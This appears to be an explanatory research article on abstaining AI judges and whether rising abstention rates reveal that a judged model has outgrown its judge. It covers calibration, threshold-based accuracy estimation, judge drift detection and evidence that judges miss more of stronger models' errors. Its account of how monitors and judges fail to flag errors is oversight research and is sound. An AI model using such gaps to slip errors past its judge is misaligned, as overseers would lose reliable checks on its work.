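# Do abstention rates show when a model has outgrown its AI judge?

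## What are abstaining AI judges, and when has a model outgrown one?

An AI judge is a language model that grades or compares the outputs of another model, the judged model. Developers use judges because having people check everything that models write is too slow and expensive. Older automatic scores mostly count the words an output shares with a reference text, which helps little when a question has many good answers. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, gave the practice its usual name, "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for "large language model"). They found that GPT-4, a leading model at the time, agreed with human preferences between chatbot answers more than 80% of the time, about as often as human raters agreed with each other.

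An abstaining judge gives each verdict a confidence score from 0 to 1, meant to estimate how likely the verdict is to be right, and withholds the verdict when the score is low. The case then goes to a stronger model or a person, which is called escalation. Judged models improve while a given judge stays the same, so an overseer would want to know whether a rising share of withheld verdicts is a sign that the judged model now produces work the judge cannot assess.

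### Where judges work and what they compare

In evaluation, a judge scores a model's answers to a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions. In training, the judge's scores are the reward that shapes the model, which researchers then call the policy. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also mentions using judges after training to check candidate answers while a model works on a problem. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a stress test of how stable judges' verdicts are, mentions using them to classify content in live products. AI companies also have language models read coding agents' logs and flag suspicious actions for human review.

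On a benchmark, a judge's wrong verdict distorts a score. In training, it rewards a mistake that the policy may learn to repeat. In monitoring, it lets a harmful action through.

*From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) represents the judge as a function R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ), where the C's are the candidate outputs and R is a score, a ranking or a selection. With n = 1, the judge assesses a single output, for example by accepting or rejecting a solution to a maths problem. With n = 2, it picks the better of two outputs. Either kind of judge may also have a reference answer to compare against, which makes judging much easier.

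Pairwise judges are known to be influenced by the order in which answers appear. When Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 pairs of very similar answers in both orders, it gave consistent results for only 65% of the pairs. They addressed this by asking twice with the order swapped and declaring a tie if the verdicts conflicted, which is a crude form of abstention that uses no confidence score.

### The abstention rule

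Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, give the rule in its standard form. Let x be a case (a question together with the output or outputs under assessment), f(x) the judge's verdict, c(x) its confidence and λ a threshold between 0 and 1. Then:

- if c(x) ≥ λ, the judge gives the verdict f(x);
- if c(x) < λ, it gives none.

A higher λ leaves fewer verdicts, and if the confidence scores are informative, the remaining verdicts are more often right. Jung and colleagues set λ using a few hundred human-labelled cases, so that agreement with people stays above a chosen level with high probability. Other designs abstain on different grounds. The judge in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) first makes a shortlist that very probably contains the output people prefer, then names a single winner only if the choice passes a statistical test.

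The rule doesn't specify how to measure c(x). Developers can use the probability that the model assigns to its own verdict, or they can ask the judge how confident it is. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) prompts the judge to choose between two outputs and give a confidence from 0 to 100. Developers can also run the judge several times and count how often it returns the same verdict. Jung and colleagues simulate different annotators by showing the judge examples of different people's preferences, then measure how often the simulated annotators agree. The choice of method depends partly on access. *Jagged Judges* points out that many leading models no longer expose their probabilities to outside users.

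### One hundred judged answers

The table below shows an invented example with λ = 0.8, in which a judge assesses 100 answers one at a time. Of these answers, 60 are correct and 40 are wrong.

| Judge's leaning and confidence | Correct answers | Wrong answers | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept, at least 0.8 | 48 | 10 | 58 |
| Reject, at least 0.8 | 2 | 20 | 22 |
| Accept, below 0.8 (abstains) | 6 | 6 | 12 |
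| Reject, below 0.8 (abstains) | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The judge gives a verdict on 80 of the 100 answers, so its coverage is 80% and its abstention rate is 20%. Of those verdicts, 68 are right, which is an accuracy of 85%. The other 12 are confident errors, meaning wrong verdicts given with confidence above the threshold, so nobody escalates or notices them.

Two further measures ignore the threshold and use the judge's leaning on every answer. The acceptance rate for correct outputs is 54 out of 60, or 90%, and the error detection rate is 24 out of 40, or 60%. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) defines these as the true positive rate and the true negative rate. It is useful to keep them separate because a judge that accepted everything would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and would still be right on 60 of the 100 answers here.

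Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual share of right verdicts. If the judge's average confidence on the 80 covered answers were 0.95, it would be overconfident by ten points. Error ranking is a separate property. It is how well confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones, whatever its average level. The usual measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. If we knew only which side of 0.8 each verdict's confidence fell on, the judge in the table would score about 0.66.

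Calibration and the ability to rank errors can diverge in real judges. Jung and colleagues measured GPT-4-turbo's confidence on a set of chatbot comparisons, using both the model's own probabilities and the confidence it stated. The two measures had almost the same calibration error, 0.217 and 0.215, but the probabilities ranked errors better, with an AUROC of 0.64 against 0.55. Simulated annotators did better than either, with a calibration error of 0.095 and an AUROC of 0.72. An abstention rate depends on the level of confidence as well as on the ranking. If every score rose by 0.1, the order of the cases would not change, but some of them would cross the threshold and the judge would abstain less.

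### Three meanings of "outgrown"

People who say that a model has outgrown its judge may have any of three things in mind.

Saying that a model has outgrown its judge may mean that the model solves more tasks than the judge does. This is easy to measure by giving both the same questions and comparing the shares they get right. Research on scalable oversight, the supervision of systems more capable than their supervisors, usually assumes this kind of gap. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a paper in this field, examines how a weaker judge can give a stronger model useful rewards.

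They may instead mean that the judge no longer assesses the model's outputs accurately enough for the job. Singh and colleagues study this kind of decline in judges trained on older models' answers, and find that these judges lose some accuracy on answers from newer, stronger models.

Or they may mean that the judge can no longer tell a better model from a worse one. In *Benchmarks Saturate When The Model Gets Smarter Than The Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) gave two judges reference answers and had them grade five models' answers to 4,181 olympiad-level maths problems. The benchmark's original judge, Omni-Judge, and the newer GPT-5 mini ranked the five models differently. Two mathematicians examined 100 of the 338 cases where the judges disagreed about GPT-5's answers. After excluding cases with a faulty problem or reference answer, they found Omni-Judge wrong in 96.4% of the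 remaining disagreements, mostly because it could not determine whether two expressions were equal.

A judge can be inaccurate and still rank models correctly. If a model answers a share p of the questions correctly, and the judge has acceptance rate A and error detection rate D, the judge accepts a share pA + (1 − p)(1 − D) of the model's answers. With the table's values, A = 0.9 and D = 0.6, this share is 0.4 + 0.5p, so a true gap of ten points between two models shrinks to five, but their order stays the same. The order can break when the judge's rates differ between models. For example, a better model might answer 70 of 100 questions correctly but in an unfamiliar form, so that the judge accepts only 80% of its correct answers. If the judge still detects 60% of its errors, it accepts 68 of the model's answers, fewer than the 70 it accepts from the weaker model in the table.

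Scores can also bunch together for reasons unrelated to the judge. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the ceiling. In that case, the questions may have become too easy.

For oversight, the accuracy of a judge's verdicts matters most, because an overseer acts on them. A model has outgrown its judge when its increased capability has made the judge's verdicts on its outputs too inaccurate for their purpose. Accuracy here covers all the judge's leanings, including those it withholds when it abstains. Otherwise, a judge that escalated every hard case could never count as outgrown, however inaccurate its leanings were. Singh and colleagues treat the questions and the responses as separate sources of change, and a fall in accuracy can be attributed to the model only if the questions are held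 fixed.

### Why a weaker solver can still be a good judge

A model can solve far more problems than its judge without outgrowing it, because checking an answer can be easier than finding one. Multiplying two primes to confirm a factorisation is quick, while finding the factors of a large number can take a huge amount of computation. Similarly, anyone can check a proposed Hamiltonian cycle, a closed route through a network that visits each point exactly once, but finding one may require a very long search. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) uses this task and proves that a language model whose own probabilities serve as the score can learn to separate right answers from wrong ones without becoming able to produce right answers efficiently.

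The asymmetry extends beyond mathematics. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and tested them throughout training. The models learned to confirm or reject a proposed answer before they could produce the answer themselves. Davidson and colleagues distinguish this factual gap from a computational one, as in factoring, and an aesthetic one, as when a reader recognises great prose but can't write it. Aesthetic judgements are the hardest to study because there is no agreed answer to mark them against.

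How much this helps a weak judge depends on the wrong answers it has to reject. Davidson and colleagues point out that a model checking a claim about the capital of France will reject "Banana" far more readily than "London". As a model improves, it may stop making obvious errors but keep making plausible ones. The task matters as well. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-6 with JEV, a cheap commercial judge that returns only a verdict and its probabilities. JEV came within about two points of GPT-6 where the verdict could be read off the text, as when a judge compares an answer with supplied evidence. It trailed by 7 to 28 points where the judge had to work out the result for itself, in code, maths, logic puzzles or expert knowledge. Checking an answer can even be harder than producing one, since it is often easier to write a program that usually works than to establish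 that no input will break it.

A model that can solve a problem may still misjudge answers to it. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of answers to ten maths questions, in both orders, and in 14 of the 20 trials it called an incorrect answer correct. It could solve at least some of these problems when asked separately, but the answers it was shown misled it. Asking it to reason step by step cut the failures to 6, and supplying a reference answer cut them to 3. Davidson and colleagues found a similar problem with facts that change. After further training, their models produced the new answer but also continued to confirm the old one.

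### Two expectations about abstention

Because solving ability is an unreliable guide, an overseer needs another sign that a judge cannot assess a model's work. The abstention rate is attractive because it takes no extra effort to record and needs no correct answers for comparison. If the judge becomes less confident when it cannot assess the work, it should abstain more often as the model becomes more capable than the judge. But whatever stops the judge from seeing an error may also stop it from doubting its verdict, in which case abstentions would not rise.

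Suppose a stronger model replaces the one in the table, and the judge's overall accuracy drops from 78% to 64%, too low for the job. If the hope is right, the judge might now abstain on 60 answers and give 40 verdicts, 34 of them correct. Its accuracy on the covered cases would stay at 85%, with only 6 errors. If the rival expectation is right, the judge might still abstain on 20 answers and give 80 verdicts, 54 of them correct. The dashboard would look the same as last month, even though 26 of the judge's confident verdicts were wrong.

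Li and colleagues' experiments with JEV provide evidence both for and against using abstention rates this way. With a threshold fixed in advance, their system escalated 25% of the pairs in RewardBench, a set of ordinary preference comparisons on which JEV is about 92% accurate, and 65% of those in JudgeBench, a harder set on which JEV's accuracy falls to about 79%. The system therefore escalated more often where JEV was less accurate, as hoped. However, on 200 general responses with no reference text, JEV and two GPT models matched the human labels only 54% to 56% of the time, close to chance, while their average confidence ranged from 0.91 to 0.96. JEV's confidence was no better than chance at identifying its errors. Some of those labels may be wrong, since Li and colleagues found faulty labels in another part of the same dataset, but the high confidence is still a reason for caution.

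Both comparisons change the task, so they don't show what happens when the questions stay the same and the judged model gets stronger. Few published studies vary the judged model's strength while recording the judge's confidence, and most of the evidence comes from tasks with known answers.

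## What moves a judge's abstention rate?

An overseer can measure the abstention rate without knowing the correct answers, and so can track it even for work that no one can check. But anything that changes the judge's confidence scores also changes the rate, whether or not the judge has become less accurate. Some of these changes lower the rate while the judge misses more errors.

### How a better model can lower the rate

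Take a judge that assesses one output at a time, and let b be the share of the judged model's outputs that are correct. Since every output is either correct or wrong,

abstention rate = b × P(abstain | output correct) + (1 − b) × P(abstain | output wrong).

The two probabilities are the share of correct outputs and the share of wrong outputs on which the judge abstains. In the earlier example of one hundred answers, b was 0.6. The judge abstained on 10 of the 60 correct answers and 10 of the 40 wrong ones, so its abstention rate was 20%.

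Suppose another judge abstains on 10% of correct outputs and 30% of wrong ones, and the model improves from b = 0.5 to b = 0.8. The table below uses invented numbers to show some possible results. The last column gives the share of all outputs that are wrong and receive a verdict, whether or not that verdict is right.

| Situation | b | Abstains on correct | Abstains on wrong | Abstention rate | Wrong outputs with a verdict |
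|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.5 | 10% | 30% | 20% | 35% |
| Better model, same judge behaviour | 0.8 | 10% | 30% | 14% | 14% |
| Better model, fewer abstentions on errors | 0.8 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 18% |
| Better model, more abstentions on errors | 0.8 | 10% | 60% | 20% | 8% |
| Better model, more abstentions on correct outputs | 0.8 | 20% | 10% | 18% | 18% |

The abstention rate first drops from 20% to 14% because the model makes fewer mistakes. If the judge then stops noticing errors and abstains on only 10% of them, the rate drops again, to 10%. Someone who sees only the rate can't tell whether it fell because the model improved or because the judge got worse at noticing errors.

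In the fourth row, the judge does what an overseer would hope and abstains on 60% of the better model's subtler errors, twice as many as before, yet the overall abstention rate only returns to 20%. In the last row, the judge abstains on more correct answers, perhaps because they take an unfamiliar form, and on few of the errors. The overall rate is four points higher than in the second row, but more wrong outputs go unescalated.

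As the model improves, the judge's abstentions on errors also have less effect on the overall rate. At b = 0.95, the rate would rise by only 3.5 points if the judge went from abstaining on 30% of errors to abstaining on all of them, but by 9.5 points if it went from abstaining on 10% of correct outputs to abstaining on 20%.

All this assumes that the judge initially abstains more often on wrong outputs than on correct ones. If it rejected most wrong outputs but often abstained on correct ones, a better model would raise the abstention rate even if the judge didn't change. An overseer could settle this by measuring the abstention rates on wrong and correct outputs separately, but that requires knowing which outputs are correct.

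### Estimating accuracy from a threshold

Researchers tried to infer accuracy from confidence before AI judges became common. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) introduced average thresholded confidence. This method uses cases with known answers to set a threshold t, so that the share of those cases with confidence below t equals the classifier's error rate on them. The share of new, unlabelled cases below the same t is then the estimated error rate on the new data.

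That estimate is an abstention rate with a specially chosen threshold. The judge in the earlier example leaned toward the correct verdict on 78 of 100 answers, so the method would set t so that 22% of the judge's confidence scores fall below it. If 30% of the scores on a new model's answers fell below t, the method would estimate the judge's accuracy at 70%.

Garg and colleagues tested the method on image and text classifiers. On most datasets, its estimate was on average within about six percentage points of the true accuracy, and it was typically two to four times as accurate as earlier methods. It did worse when the new images belonged to the same classes but showed varieties missing from the training data, such as unfamiliar kinds of animal. In those tests, the average error of the method's better version ranged from about 7 to 18 points. Outputs from a more capable model may be more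 like these unfamiliar varieties than like blurred or noisy versions of familiar images.

They also proved that no such method can work in general. Even if we knew exactly how cases and right answers were related in the old data, and which cases occur in the new data, we couldn't determine accuracy on the new data without assumptions that fix how likely each answer is to be right for each new case. A judge's confidence depends only on the case, so if two different sets of right answers are compatible with the data, the judge could be accurate under one and inaccurate under the other with identical confidence scores.

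Two common assumptions would be enough:

- Under covariate shift, the mix of cases changes but the right answer for any given case does not. The new cases must also be of kinds that the labelled data covered.
- Under label shift, the proportions of the classes change, but each class looks the same as before. For a judge, this would mean that wrong outputs become rarer without becoming harder to recognise.

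Garg and colleagues construct an example in which the same unlabelled data fit both assumptions but imply different error rates.

Covariate shift and label shift may not hold when the judged model gets stronger. Whether a solution to a maths problem is correct doesn't depend on which model wrote it, so the first half of covariate shift holds. But the stronger model may produce kinds of solution that the labelled data never included. Label shift fails if the remaining errors are the more plausible ones. Garg and colleagues also show, in a simplified mathematical model, that their method overestimates accuracy when the feature that truly separates the classes takes less extreme values, making cases less clear-cut.

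Later work has extended the method without removing the need for assumptions. *Ranked from Within* (2024) applies it to models that handle both images and text, with the threshold set on an existing benchmark. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) reviews the assumptions researchers have used, such as knowing the proportions of the classes in the new data or supposing that the classifier is still calibrated there. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) shows that collecting more unlabelled cases doesn't help, because they describe the inputs more precisely but don't determine which answers belong to them. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that most research on the problem relies on strong assumptions about where the change in the data comes from.

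Estimates of accuracy based on a model's confidence can be far off when the data change. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) reports that, in tests of image classifiers and similar systems, average thresholded confidence misjudged accuracy by about 3 points under one change of data and about 36 under another. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) reports that average confidence can also exceed accuracy in radar detectors when conditions change.

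*Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) describes a threshold that failed on a new benchmark. The threshold belongs to a small classifier that reads a video model's internal state and predicts whether the model has seen enough of a video to answer a question. On the new benchmark, the classifier was right 14% of the time with its original threshold, against 87% with a threshold chosen for that benchmark. Choosing the new threshold required labels. One standard correction needs no labels, but it starts from the share of cases above the threshold, so it doesn't help when the threshold itself is wrong.

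None of these experiments tested an AI judge on a steadily improving model. The impossibility result still applies to judges, because it doesn't depend on what kind of system produces the verdicts.

A judge could abstain exactly as often as it is wrong and still escalate the wrong cases. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar mismatch in models trained to decide, before attempting a problem, whether to solve it or pass it to a stronger system. One model chose to attempt 82.4% of a set of maths problems, close to the 81.8% it could solve. But only 79.0% of its individual decisions were right, because it often kept problems it couldn't solve and passed on ones it could.

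### Harder and more subjective questions

Harder questions can raise the abstention rate because the model makes more mistakes, which lowers b, and because the judge may find each answer harder to assess. The JEV system described earlier escalated a much larger share of pairs on the harder of its two benchmarks. People may also bring harder work to a model once it improves, so the rate on live traffic could rise even if the judge would have abstained just as often on the old model's answers to the same questions. Running both models on a fixed set of questions separates the effect of the new model from the effect of harder questions.

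A judge may also abstain because a question has no agreed answer. Jung and colleagues tested whether their judges abstained on cases that people also found debatable. They collected three to five human annotations for each pair of chatbot answers and measured the share of annotators who chose the majority's answer. This share averaged 0.815 on pairs where the judges abstained and 0.902 on pairs they judged, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The two groups of pairs didn't differ significantly in the difference in length between the answers or in how many words the answers shared, so these surface features don't seem to explain the abstentions.

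Annotators choosing at random would score roughly 0.69 to 0.75 on this measure, depending on how many there were. People therefore agreed more than chance would predict even on the abstained pairs, and many of those pairs probably had an answer that most people would accept. But some abstentions reflect differences in taste, and a person who receives such a case can only add one more opinion. The method of measuring confidence may also matter. Jung and colleagues' simulated annotators are well suited to finding questions that divide people, but a confidence score that a judge states directly may not follow human disagreement as closely.

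Unclear instructions can have a similar effect. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared judges that scored outputs against a rubric, a list of written criteria, and could abstain. Most of the language models' abstentions came from one set of dialogues, and nearly all of those concerned one criterion, how well the chatbot recovered from errors. The human labelers may have applied a condition that the written criterion left out. Breaking the abstention rate down by criterion would reveal such a problem, and rewording the criterion might fix it.

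### Answers of nearly equal quality

Judges that compare two outputs may also abstain because there is little to choose between them. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning comparisons into rankings, gives each item i a strength θᵢ and sets the probability that i beats j at

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ)).

If the gap in strength is 1, the better item wins about 73% of the time. If the gap is 0.2, it wins about 55% of the time, so even a good judge will often be undecided.

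Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, used texts that people had already ranked to measure how a judge's consistency varies with the gap between two texts. GPT-5.4-mini compared school reading passages for ease of understanding, seeing each pair in both orders. It made the same choice both times for 96% of the pairs in the quarter with the largest gaps, but only 66% in the quarter with the smallest. Brocai and Becker treat a reversed choice as a tie. They add that gaps are narrower when a set of questions produces uniformly strong or uniformly weak answers.

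How a model's improvement affects abstentions therefore depends on what the judge compares it with. If the comparison is with a fixed, weaker model, the gap widens and abstentions should fall. But if the other model is also approaching the best possible answer, abstentions should rise because the gap narrows, even if the judge's ability hasn't changed. Brocai and Becker's texts were written by people, so this prediction still needs testing on models of increasing strength.

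Forcing a judge to choose may conceal its indecision. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judges compare summaries, of similar relative lengths, of 200 science articles. When the judges had to pick a winner, they chose the same position in both orders for 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. They usually favoured the summary placed next to the article. When they could answer "Equal", the pairs they called equal in both orders were more similar than the pairs they decided. Adding this option would therefore turn some arbitrary choices into abstentions, so the abstention rate would jump even if the judge were just as capable as before.

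A confidence threshold may miss this kind of indecision. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, asked four small open models which of two passages better answered a search query, using pairs that human assessors had graded differently. When the passages switched order, the models contradicted themselves on 24% to 45% of the pairs, and more often when the grades were close. In about 75% of these contradictions, their confidence was above 0.95 in both orders. Judges are often overconfident in this way, as a later section describes. A rule that abstains when the two orders disagree would have escalated all of these pairs, while a rule with a threshold of 0.95 would have accepted the judge's verdict on most of them. So near-equal answers can raise the abstention rate a lot under one rule and hardly at all under another.

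### Missing and malformed verdicts

Sometimes a judge gives a verdict that the software can't read, or gives no verdict. If a dashboard counts these cases as abstentions, a formatting fault can look like uncertainty. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of judges' sensitivity to prompt wording, separates readable verdicts, refusals and malformed outputs. If refusals counted as verdicts, a judge that refused everything would appear perfectly consistent.

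*Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports that about 24% of one judge's responses contained no readable verdict because a length limit cut off the verdict at the end. When the software required a fixed output format, at least 99.8% of the verdicts were valid.

The judged model's writing style can also affect the abstention rate. *DrugClaw and DrugAudit* (2026) evaluates a system with different modes for answering questions about medicines. Judges gave unreadable verdicts on 47% to 50% of answers from a mode that writes prose with many separate claims, and on 30% to 35% of answers from another mode. Which mode ranked higher depended on whether the evaluation dropped these cases or counted them as failures. A new model that makes more claims per answer could therefore receive more unreadable verdicts even if its answers were no harder to assess.

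The opposite problem occurs when software extracts a verdict before the judge has reached one. To save time, some systems read only the probabilities of the judge's first token (the first word or piece of a word it would write) instead of letting it write an answer. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, measured how often judges would have begun with a verdict. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, would have done so for 100% of the answer pairs on a benchmark of short comparisons and 51% on one of technical questions. Changing the labels of the two answers from X and Y to 1 and 2 raised the technical benchmark's figure to 68%.

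On 924 pairs across the Qwen3 judges, the judge would have begun its reply with something other than a verdict in at least one order. Reading a verdict from the first token anyway gave the same position in both orders for 829 of these pairs, and for 827 of them it was the first position. Confidence taken from that token would therefore partly measure the judge's tendency to favour the first answer. Like the abstention rate, the share of pairs on which a judge begins with a verdict can be measured without correct answers, and it varies with the task and the format.

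### Changes to the judge

Developers can change the abstention rate directly by adjusting the judge's settings. The judge in *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) takes votes from a panel to predict the results of A/B tests, which compare two versions of something such as a web page. Its coverage, the share of tests for which it makes a prediction, fell from 100% to 49% when it required a vote margin of at least 0.6, to 38% at 0.8, and to 25% when the panel had to be unanimous.

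The prompt can matter even more. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), five judges given a basic prompt that made them choose never abstained on 1,000 pairs. With another prompt, they abstained on 82% to 94% of the same pairs. Judges also behave differently under the same instructions. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reports that Falcon 40B called 88.5% of its comparisons ties, while the other model families averaged 3.4%.

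Randomness in the judge's responses also affects its abstention rate. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) estimates that lowering a Qwen judge's temperature, the setting that controls this randomness, from 1 to 0 raised abstentions by 14.7 points even as it cut wrong decisions by 12.8 points. To weigh this trade-off, the paper assigns a penalty of 1 to a wrong decision and c to an abstention, so the average penalty is P(wrong) + c × P(abstain). The lower temperature gives a smaller average penalty when c is below about 0.87, but because the estimate is uncertain, the advantage is statistically clear only when c is below 0.165.

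A developer can record these settings, but updates to the judge itself are harder to track, since many judges run on a provider's servers and may change without notice. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) examines an update from Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 in a system that selects the best 30% of a set of proposals. With everything else fixed, 59% of the selection changed, and the new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a test of judges that mark essays, all five version changes altered how severely the judge marked. One update to Claude Sonnet improved its agreement score and the next reduced it. Neither study recorded abstention, but an update that changes scores this much could easily change confidence as well.

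### Separating a changed judge from a changed model

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) offers a way to tell whether a change in scores comes from the judge or from the system it assesses. At regular intervals, the current judge rescores one of a fixed set of human-scored outputs, called anchors. Because the anchors and their human scores never change, only a change in the judge can shift the average gap between its scores and the human ones.

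To detect a shift, the method treats each new score as a bet. Let y be the judge's score for an anchor and h the human score, both from 0 to 1. The gap is g = (y − h + 1)/2, and g₀ is its average before monitoring began. To test whether the judge has become harsher, the method starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it after each anchor by

1 + λ(g₀ − g),

where λ, here the size of the bet, depends only on earlier results. A similar bet with the sign reversed tests whether the judge has become more lenient. If the judge hasn't changed, these bets are fair and the stake has no tendency to grow. The chance that it ever reaches 100 times its starting value is then at most 1%. With five scoring criteria and two directions there are ten bets, so an alarm at 100 keeps the total chance of a false alarm at or below 10%, however long the monitoring continues.

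A second monitor checks for falling scores on the system's live outputs. If only this monitor raises an alarm, the method attributes the problem to the system. If the anchors trigger an alarm first, or within a set number of outputs after the live monitor does, the method attributes the problem to the judge. The method waits because a harsher judge also lowers the live scores, and the live monitor may react sooner.

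Li tested the method on chatbot answers and on summaries, with 60 simulated runs for each condition. One real change was an update from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which made scores slightly more lenient. With 200 anchors and one re-scored after every five outputs, the method detected the update in all 60 runs on chatbot answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries. With 50 anchors and one re-scored after every 20 outputs, it detected the update in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

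The other real change was a stricter prompt. With a waiting period of 300 outputs, the method correctly identified the change in the judge in 110 of 120 runs on chatbot answers and in every run on summaries. Half of these runs also included a real decline in the system, which the method isn't designed to identify after it finds a change in the judge. A common alternative, which repeats an ordinary significance test on recent scores after every new observation, raised false alarms in 75% of the chatbot runs where nothing had changed.

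Li's method tracks scores, but an overseer could record abstentions on the anchors in the same way. If the abstention rate rose on both the anchors and the live outputs, a change in the judge would be a likely cause. If it rose only on the live outputs, the cause would more likely be the questions, the answers or their format. Li notes that the anchors need refreshing when the standard behind the human scores changes.

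However, the anchors are old outputs, so a judge that hasn't changed will score them as accurately as before, even if the current model makes errors the judge can't detect. The live monitor wouldn't flag this either, because it looks for falling scores and undetected errors don't lower them. To find out whether a model has outgrown an unchanged judge, an overseer needs to test the judge on that model's outputs, using questions with known answers.

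## How does judging accuracy change as the judged model gets stronger?

Tests on questions with known answers suggest that, as a model improves, a judge keeps accepting the model's correct answers but rejects fewer of its wrong ones. The most detailed evidence comes from Zhou and colleagues, who had 15 language models answer the same questions and then had each one judge the answers.

### Fifteen models as judges and judged models

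The models were GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They answered 2,347 maths problems (from school exercises to competition level), 1,196 multiple-choice questions from 14 university subjects, and 901 questions that test reasoning about short texts, logic or graduate-level science. Each model attempted each question 64 times. As a judge, each model received a question and one answer, without a reference answer, and wrote out its reasoning before labelling the answer correct or incorrect.

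Zhou and colleagues measured error detection only on questions that every model got wrong at least once, so that the questions were the same for all models. They took one wrong answer per question from each model. They measured the acceptance rate on questions that every model got right at least once.

In most pairings, the judge accepted more than 70% of the correct answers, approaching 100% for the strongest models. But judges rejected a much smaller share of the wrong answers as the judged model got stronger. Qwen2.5-72B, the largest open judge, rejected 68% of the wrong maths solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B, a smaller but newer model that solves more of the hard problems than the judge. The trend was similar in all three subject areas and for nearly every judge, so it doesn't depend on both models coming from the Qwen family.

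Zhou and colleagues repeated the test with two judges that reason at length before answering, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge, and two other prompts, one of which told the judge to solve the problem first. Each time, error detection fell as the judged model got stronger, though longer reasoning helped the judges find errors on easier questions.

All these models date from 2024 and 2025, and current models are much stronger. The experiment shows the direction of the change over a wide range of abilities, but the exact rates may not hold for newer pairings of judge and judged model.

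### What overall accuracy can hide

Even if the judge detects a smaller share of a stronger model's errors, its overall accuracy may not fall, because the stronger model also makes fewer errors. The table below uses the two error detection rates that Zhou and colleagues measured. The other inputs are invented.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (invented) | 50% | 80% |
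| Acceptance rate for correct outputs (invented) | 90% | 95% |
| Error detection rate (measured) | 68% | 17% |
| Judge's overall accuracy | 79% | 79% |
| Share of accepted answers that are correct | 74% | 82% |
| Accepted errors as a share of all answers | 16% | 17% |

About 79% of the judge's verdicts are correct for both models. Keeping only the answers it accepts raises the share of correct answers from 50% to 74% for the weaker model, but only from 80% to 82% for the stronger one. A judge that accepted every answer from the stronger model would be right 80% of the time, slightly more often than this judge.

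If this judge's job is to catch errors, the stronger model has outgrown it, because the judge now misses five out of six of that model's errors. An overseer who tracked only overall accuracy would see no change.

Zhou and colleagues observed the same effect when they used GPT-4o to filter answers. On a set of fairly easy maths problems, the filter cut the gap between Gemma2-9B and the larger Gemma2-27B from 10.3 points to 2.5, because the smaller model's errors were easier to remove. For the strongest models, filtering raised the share of correct answers by at most 10 points.

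The judges in this experiment gave only a verdict, with no confidence score, so the results don't show whether a judge with a confidence threshold would have abstained on the errors these judges missed.

### Why a stronger model's errors are harder to find

Weaker models often make mistakes that a judge can spot without solving the problem. One problem in the experiment was to find the probability that two numbers, each chosen at random from the first six primes, have an even sum. Llama-3.1-8B's answer correctly stated that choosing 2 and an odd prime gives an odd sum, but then counted those cases as even and gave the probability as 100%. Qwen2.5-72B rejected the answer.

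A stronger model is more likely to overlook a case early and then reason consistently from there, so none of the later steps look wrong. To check this, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini search wrong answers for three kinds of obvious fault: contradictions, basic mistakes in arithmetic or facts, and a missing final answer. These faults became less common as the models got stronger.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is correlational. Researchers could test it directly by adding obvious faults to a strong model's wrong answers and checking whether judges then reject them.

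*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), a benchmark of seven judges, provides further evidence that the source of an error matters. It includes a second set of test cases, generated by a Claude model, that were up to 40 points harder for the judges than the original cases, even though the two sets were matched for subtlety. The judges ranked the same on four of the five comparable conditions. A test on one model's errors may therefore identify the better of two judges, but it is a poor guide to how many errors either would catch in another model's work.

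Faulty answer keys may exaggerate the fall in error detection. If a benchmark's official answer is wrong, a correct answer counts as an error, and a judge that accepts it appears to have missed an error. Strong models are more likely to give such answers, so faulty keys would affect their results most. In their study of olympiad problems, Ballon and colleagues had to exclude some cases for this reason. Zhou and colleagues rechecked apparent mismatches with other software and two language models, which helps with correct answers in an unusual format but can't correct the key. It is unclear how much of the fall faulty keys explain.

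### Questions the judge can't answer

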